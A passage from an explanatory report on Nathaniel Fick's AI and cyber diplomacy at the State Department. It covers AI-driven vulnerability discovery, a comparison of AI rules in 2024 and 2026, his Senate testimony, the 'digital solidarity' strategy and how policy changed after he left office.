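Fick said the benefit he was most excited about was using AI to write better software, so that "the bug rate" would "go way down". He linked it to the national cybersecurity strategy of March 2023, which aimed to shift responsibility for security from users to the companies that make software.

The research available when he spoke was discouraging. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Hammond Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, in 89 situations where security mistakes were likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable. Models have improved so much since then that the figure is now mainly useful as a baseline for comparison.

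By 2026 AI's largest visible effect was on finding flaws in existing software. In May the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a "Patch Wave", a surge of security fixes as AI uncovered hidden flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026). Martin reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates in the months after the Five Eyes warning of June.

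A fix may deal with a flaw that had been there for years, so a record number of fixes does not show that software has become worse or that Fick's bug rate has fallen. Measuring a change in that rate would require a count of the flaws in newly written code.

A flaw is also more dangerous after people learn of it and before anyone fixes it. Maintainers have to check each report and release a fix without breaking anything else, and then users have to install it. Attackers can skip all of this, which is one reason AI may help them first even if it eventually makes software safer.

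### Binding rules in 2024 and 2026

Governments had written some binding rules within a year of Fick's remarks, but fewer than the phrase "less than a year" might suggest. In August 2024, he told The Washington Times (2024) that Western nations had an "emerging consensus" on governing AI but nothing final.

| Jurisdiction | Rules on 21 June 2024 | Rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | An executive order required developers to report the largest training runs and their safety tests | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025; Congress has passed no law on the safety of advanced models |
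| American states | No state law on the developers of the most advanced models | California's law is in force; laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | AI Act adopted but not yet in force | Duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 |
| China | Rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023 | The same rules, and a duty to label AI-made content since September 2025 |
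| Worldwide | No AI agency with powers of inspection | Still none |

The American order of 2023 would not have covered the fifth model, because it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1. The order's threshold was meant for later, larger models, so a developer could have released an open model as capable as the ones that worried Fick without having to report it. The European threshold for the strictest duties is ten times lower and covers models of that size.

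The newer state laws mainly require disclosure. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not apply to a small company that released a powerful open model.

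## November 2023 to January 2025: AI in American diplomacy

Fick had no power to write any of these laws. His job was to win over other governments, and his ideas about how to do it date from early 2023, when the United States had little AI policy to offer them.

### An open offer instead of a club

At the February 2023 event where he told the ChatGPT anecdote, Fick also argued against presenting technology policy as a contest with Russia and China. He said there are many "middle-ground states" where "that message doesn't resonate" (Washington Times, 2023). These countries, also called hedging states, avoid siding firmly with either the United States or China.

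In April he applied this to an idea circulating in think tanks, a "T12" or "T15" of "techno-democracies" that would make technology policy together. He told the Defense Writers Group that the idea was simple and clean but would inevitably come down to "who's in, who's out". He thought a positive offer would let small countries near China side with the United States on particular issues "without appearing to be forced to make a choice".

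He also objected on practical grounds that governments rarely close an old body when they create a new one. He preferred to bring technology into existing organisations, and gave the example of the Global Forum on Technology, which the United States and Britain had launched inside the OECD. But most OECD members are also wealthy democracies, and neither India nor Indonesia was a member. Working there avoided the cost of a new secretariat but did not reach many of the governments he most wanted to persuade.

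### The Senate hearing

By the time Fick testified to the Senate on 15 November 2023, he could cite several agreements on AI. Seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House in July, and eight more had joined in September. In October the G7 issued a code of conduct for AI developers that drew heavily on those commitments, and President Biden signed his executive order on AI. In early November, 28 countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain that Fick attended.

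In his written testimony, *Statement for the Record* (2023), Fick wrote that "in the realm of geopolitical competition, tech is the game". He described technologies, not just AI, as "transforming every aspect of our foreign policy". He also wrote that the decisions governments were making about AI would define the world for decades.

Fick told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the company commitments covered safety, security and trust. Safety meant keeping models from giving the most dangerous answers, security meant protecting the models themselves, and trust meant helping people recognise AI-made content. The government had started with voluntary commitments because they were quick and did not slow American companies down. Fick wanted companies around the world to adopt the commitments, and governments then to base their own codes on them.

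The senators doubted that this would restrain adversaries. Ben Cardin, the Democratic chairman, asked what would happen to countries that ignored the rules, and James Risch, the senior Republican, asked whether anybody thought China or Russia would comply voluntarily. Fick replied that the commitments bound companies, not states. He proposed dealing with adversaries through faster innovation, export controls on advanced chips, and norms that would give the United States "the legitimacy and the moral authority" to criticise those who broke them. Of these, only export controls directly restrain a rival. Cardin said the committee would wait patiently for better recommendations.

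China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Cardin asked in writing whether China should have been at the summit. The official answer, given in Fick's name, was that Britain had issued the invitation and that China's endorsement of a text mentioning human rights and transparency served American interests. Robert Menendez asked about AI in nuclear weapons systems on the day Biden met President Xi Jinping. Fick defended talking to China as valuable in itself. A year later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance.

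### Arguing with Europe, and with Washington

Fick was more combative about the AI Act, which the European Union was finishing. He told Senator Pete Ricketts that events had overtaken it because the first draft predated ChatGPT. He also said that it would hinder police cooperation, protect intellectual property poorly and deter people from starting AI companies in Europe. He had made this case to President Macron in France the week before. He said that continental Europe had largely "regulated itself out of the cloud services era".

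His point about the draft's age was out of date three weeks later, when European negotiators agreed on a text with rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. His cloud argument is also weaker than he made it sound. The largest cloud companies are American, as he said, but Europe's divided markets and smaller pool of venture capital could explain that just as well as regulation does.

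At the same hearing he argued that allies should replace "digital sovereignty" with "digital solidarity". Digital sovereignty generally means a country's control over its own data, infrastructure and technology suppliers. Fick wanted allies to coordinate research spending and make their rules compatible so companies could sell into one large market. For the AI Act, this meant asking Europe to move towards the American position.

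Fick acknowledged that American foreign policy is rarely stronger than the domestic policy behind it, and an example came up at the hearing. The US Trade Representative had just dropped American support for rules on the free flow of data at the World Trade Organization. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked whether anyone had consulted Fick. "I read about the decision in the press, Senator," he replied. In its written answers, the department also conceded that the lack of a national privacy law was "a key challenge" when it asked other countries to make commitments about data.

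In his written testimony, Fick cited an American commitment of $15 million to use AI for the UN's development goals and said that private investment had far exceeded it. According to the written answers, the department still had to "work with Congress" to provide the $15 million. It expected to spend at least $7.5 million over five years to promote responsible AI worldwide, which is very little for an offer meant to compete with China's.

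### Breadth against force

Senator Todd Young asked which countries would take part. Fick again rejected a T-12. In April he had described this as his own point of view, but he now called it "my view and the view of the Department". He said the next step was to bring the G7 code, the executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and the EU's AI Act together in one framework, open to middle-ground states willing to respect rights.

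In an early 2024 Tools and Weapons interview with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, Fick named AI governance as one of his main goals for the year. He wanted a course between a "techno-libertarian" approach and regulation heavy enough to slow growth. He called protecting American innovation "the most essential thing" but said the government would not be quite as hands-off as it had been with earlier technologies, partly because allies had complained about those policies. He advised listeners to discount claims from people who were "talking their own book", or promoting their own financial interests. This advice also applied to Smith, since Microsoft was one of the first seven companies to make the voluntary commitments Fick praised in the interview.

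In April 2023, Fick admitted that broad agreements tend to be slower and sometimes less effective, and the agreements made during his term mostly fit that pattern.

| Agreement | Who joined | China included? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, July and September 2023 | 15 companies | No | None |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 governments | No | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | None |
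| UN General Assembly resolution on AI, March 2024 | All members, without a vote | Yes | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | The United States, Britain, the EU and several others signed | No | Binds states that ratify it |

The two agreements that included China had no legal force. The only treaty had few signatories, and the United States did not ratify it while Fick was in office. The UN resolution imposed no obligations, but it is the best evidence for his approach because the United States led it and more than 120 countries, including many hedging states, co-sponsored it. A small group of countries could not have produced a resolution with such broad support.

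### Digital solidarity becomes policy

Secretary of State Antony Blinken launched the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) at the RSA Conference on 6 May 2024. Congress had required the document, and Fick's bureau led the drafting. The strategy defines digital solidarity as countries' readiness to pursue common goals, strengthen their partners' digital capabilities and support one another. Fick's own definition, in a copy of the launch page kept by American Rhetoric, added the aim that Europe would find hardest to accept, "to strive for aligned regulations and standards".

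Help for Ukraine is the clearest example of digital solidarity. When Russia invaded, American companies and officials helped move Ukrainian government data to the cloud and block cyberattacks. Blinken called this "digital solidarity in action", according to CyberScoop's *State Department wants ‘digital solidarity’ at center of tech diplomacy*. The article judged that the strategy mostly restated existing policy.

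The department treated AI as one of the most pressing tests of the idea, writing that "we will not have the luxury of time". It planned to win more support for the G7 code, lead a task force on detecting and labelling AI-made content, and help write a guide to using AI in poorer countries. It was also gathering support for a political declaration on every military use of AI, including planning and intelligence, whereas UN talks in Geneva dealt only with autonomous weapons. The department also warned that the energy needs of chips and data centres could stop countries from building their own AI. This was a real concern for hedging states, and voluntary codes did not address it.

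Officials gave different accounts of who supported digital sovereignty, the idea they were arguing against. Adam Segal, the bureau's senior adviser, said "many authoritarian states are promoting" it, in GovCIO Media & Research's *State Cyber Plan for Digital Solidarity Tackles Tech Diplomacy*. But the strategy refers to "close partners and allies" who had embraced it, and Fick had told the Senate the same. At the RSA Conference, Fick called digital sovereignty "an attractive mirage", according to InformationWeek's *Questions for the Bureau for Cyberspace and Digital Policy* (2024).

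Fick meant that no country can build everything alone, which is plainly true of advanced AI. But a government can want sovereignty only to avoid relying on suppliers that another government could cut off. Solidarity resolves this worry only if the buyer trusts future American governments as well as the current one. Reporters at the conference raised a related problem, a new law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, which was hard to reconcile with American support for an open internet. Fick said that TikTok was a unique case and "not a slippery slope". InformationWeek sent the department questions about how it would measure the strategy's success, and published them without answers.

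Later in May, Fick presented the strategy to foreign journalists in a briefing that the department transcribed as *The United States’ International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy* (2024). He said the United States should not "force a choice between different tech ecosystems" but offer a more compelling one. Members of his team had met Chinese officials in Geneva about ten days earlier to discuss AI safety, and he hoped the talks would lead to cooperation on problems such as climate and farming. Asked about cyber threats, he dismissed "scary claims" about AI-driven attacks, saying AI would strengthen defence too.

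He also praised Microsoft's investment in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and said American officials had been in close contact with both companies. G42 had agreed to give up Chinese equipment as it moved towards American partners, so at least for the most advanced technology, a customer did have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

### The Bowdoin lecture

Fick took a harsher tone at Bowdoin College in Maine on 12 November 2024, a week after Donald Trump won the presidential election, if a peace activist in the audience quoted him correctly. In *State Department speaker* (2024), a blog post signed "Bruce", the activist wrote that Fick described a competition over whether the AI systems of democracies or of authoritarian states would dominate, and then said, "If we lose this race the consequences will be catastrophic."

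The writer was openly hostile, calling out "that's a lie" during the lecture and challenging Fick over American support for Israel. His headline puts the American goal, "to dominate AI", in quotation marks, but the post doesn't attribute that statement to Fick. He also wrote that Fick had chaired an "AI task force" at the Council on Foreign Relations, but the task force Fick co-chaired was about cyberspace.

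The Bowdoin Orient's *Ambassador Fick untangles U.S. cybersecurity policy* (2024) confirms that Fick gave the lecture and that international AI policy was among his subjects. The blog is the only source for the word "catastrophic," but the sentence is plausible because it follows from his April 2023 claim that an early lead in AI can become impossible to close.

### A change of mind or a change of audience

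Fick's Bowdoin remark looks like a turn from the inclusion he advised in February 2023 to rivalry, and events could have caused such a turn. By 2024 American officials were accusing China of preparing to disrupt power and water systems in the United States, and Fick was with Blinken in Beijing when Blinken raised the issue.

But Fick had spoken of rivalry from the beginning. Nextgov/FCW covered the same February 2023 event as The Washington Times and emphasised American leadership and the need to counter adversaries. His story about losing wireless networks to Huawei dates from that spring. In the same Senate statement, he called for an affirmative vision and warned of "determined and well-resourced" adversaries. Even at the RSA Conference, where he was promoting solidarity, he said countries with the talent and the companies had "the power in the world" to influence the rules.

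Readers of the strategy divided the same way. CSIS's *A New Future for Digital Solidarity* describes a "multilateral human rights-centric approach", while CyberScoop wrote that the strategy was perhaps best understood as a summary of American policy for countering Beijing.

The record therefore fits better with the reading that Fick held one view and changed his emphasis by audience. He treated the open offer as a way to compete, and he stressed the offer to foreign journalists and the competition to senators. The two can conflict, as the G42 deal showed, but he held to both throughout.

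His tone about danger changed more clearly. In June 2023 he wanted rules quickly because a dangerous model might be less than a year away. By November he was pressing Europe not to regulate too heavily, and by May 2024 he was reassuring reporters about AI-driven attacks. This may be partly because he was speaking for an administration that now had a policy to defend.

### After Fick left office

Fick left on 20 January 2025, and much of his approach did not last the year. That April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation of the department. The plan moved the cyber bureau from the deputy secretary, whose oversight had given it influence across the department, to the official in charge of economic policy. The plan also created a separate bureau for emerging threats, including cyberattacks and hostile uses of AI. Fick had wanted to keep security, digital policy and new technology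 together because he thought nobody could discuss one without the others.

The bureau's work continued. A week after the announcement, Latesha Love-Grayer of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House subcommittee that the department led American cyber diplomacy (*Cyber Diplomacy*, 2025). But the strategy had also relied on the development agency USAID for much of its AI work in poorer countries, and the administration closed USAID in July 2025.

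The new administration kept Fick's emphasis on innovation but dropped most of his multilateral programme. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed. In September a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. Fick had not proposed central control either, but he had warned in his Senate testimony that adversaries "fill the void" when the United States pulls back.

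In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. It resembled a plan Fick had described to the Senate for trusted cables, data centres and cybersecurity across the Pacific. In December the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of selected partners cooperating on chips and AI supply chains. Pax Silica is closer to the exclusive club Fick had argued against, although it selects members for what they contribute to the supply chain rather than for being democracies.

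Allies also grew more doubtful about depending on the United States. In November 2025 France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on European digital sovereignty, which Fick had called a mirage. American policy changed within months of his departure, and this gave them a better argument for digital sovereignty than they had in 2024.

Fick has continued to warn about competition. Shortly before he left office, he cautioned against complacency in an interview with Wired, according to an event biography, Happening Next's *Are You Cyber-Savvy?*. His best-documented remarks since then concern innovation in general. At his old college in November 2025, he called for "innovation first" immigration and tax policies, according to The Dartmouth's *Former U.S. ambassador-at-large Nathaniel Fick ’99 praises America’s ‘successful innovation economy’* (2025). Immigration policy matters for AI because American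 laboratories recruit many of their researchers from abroad.
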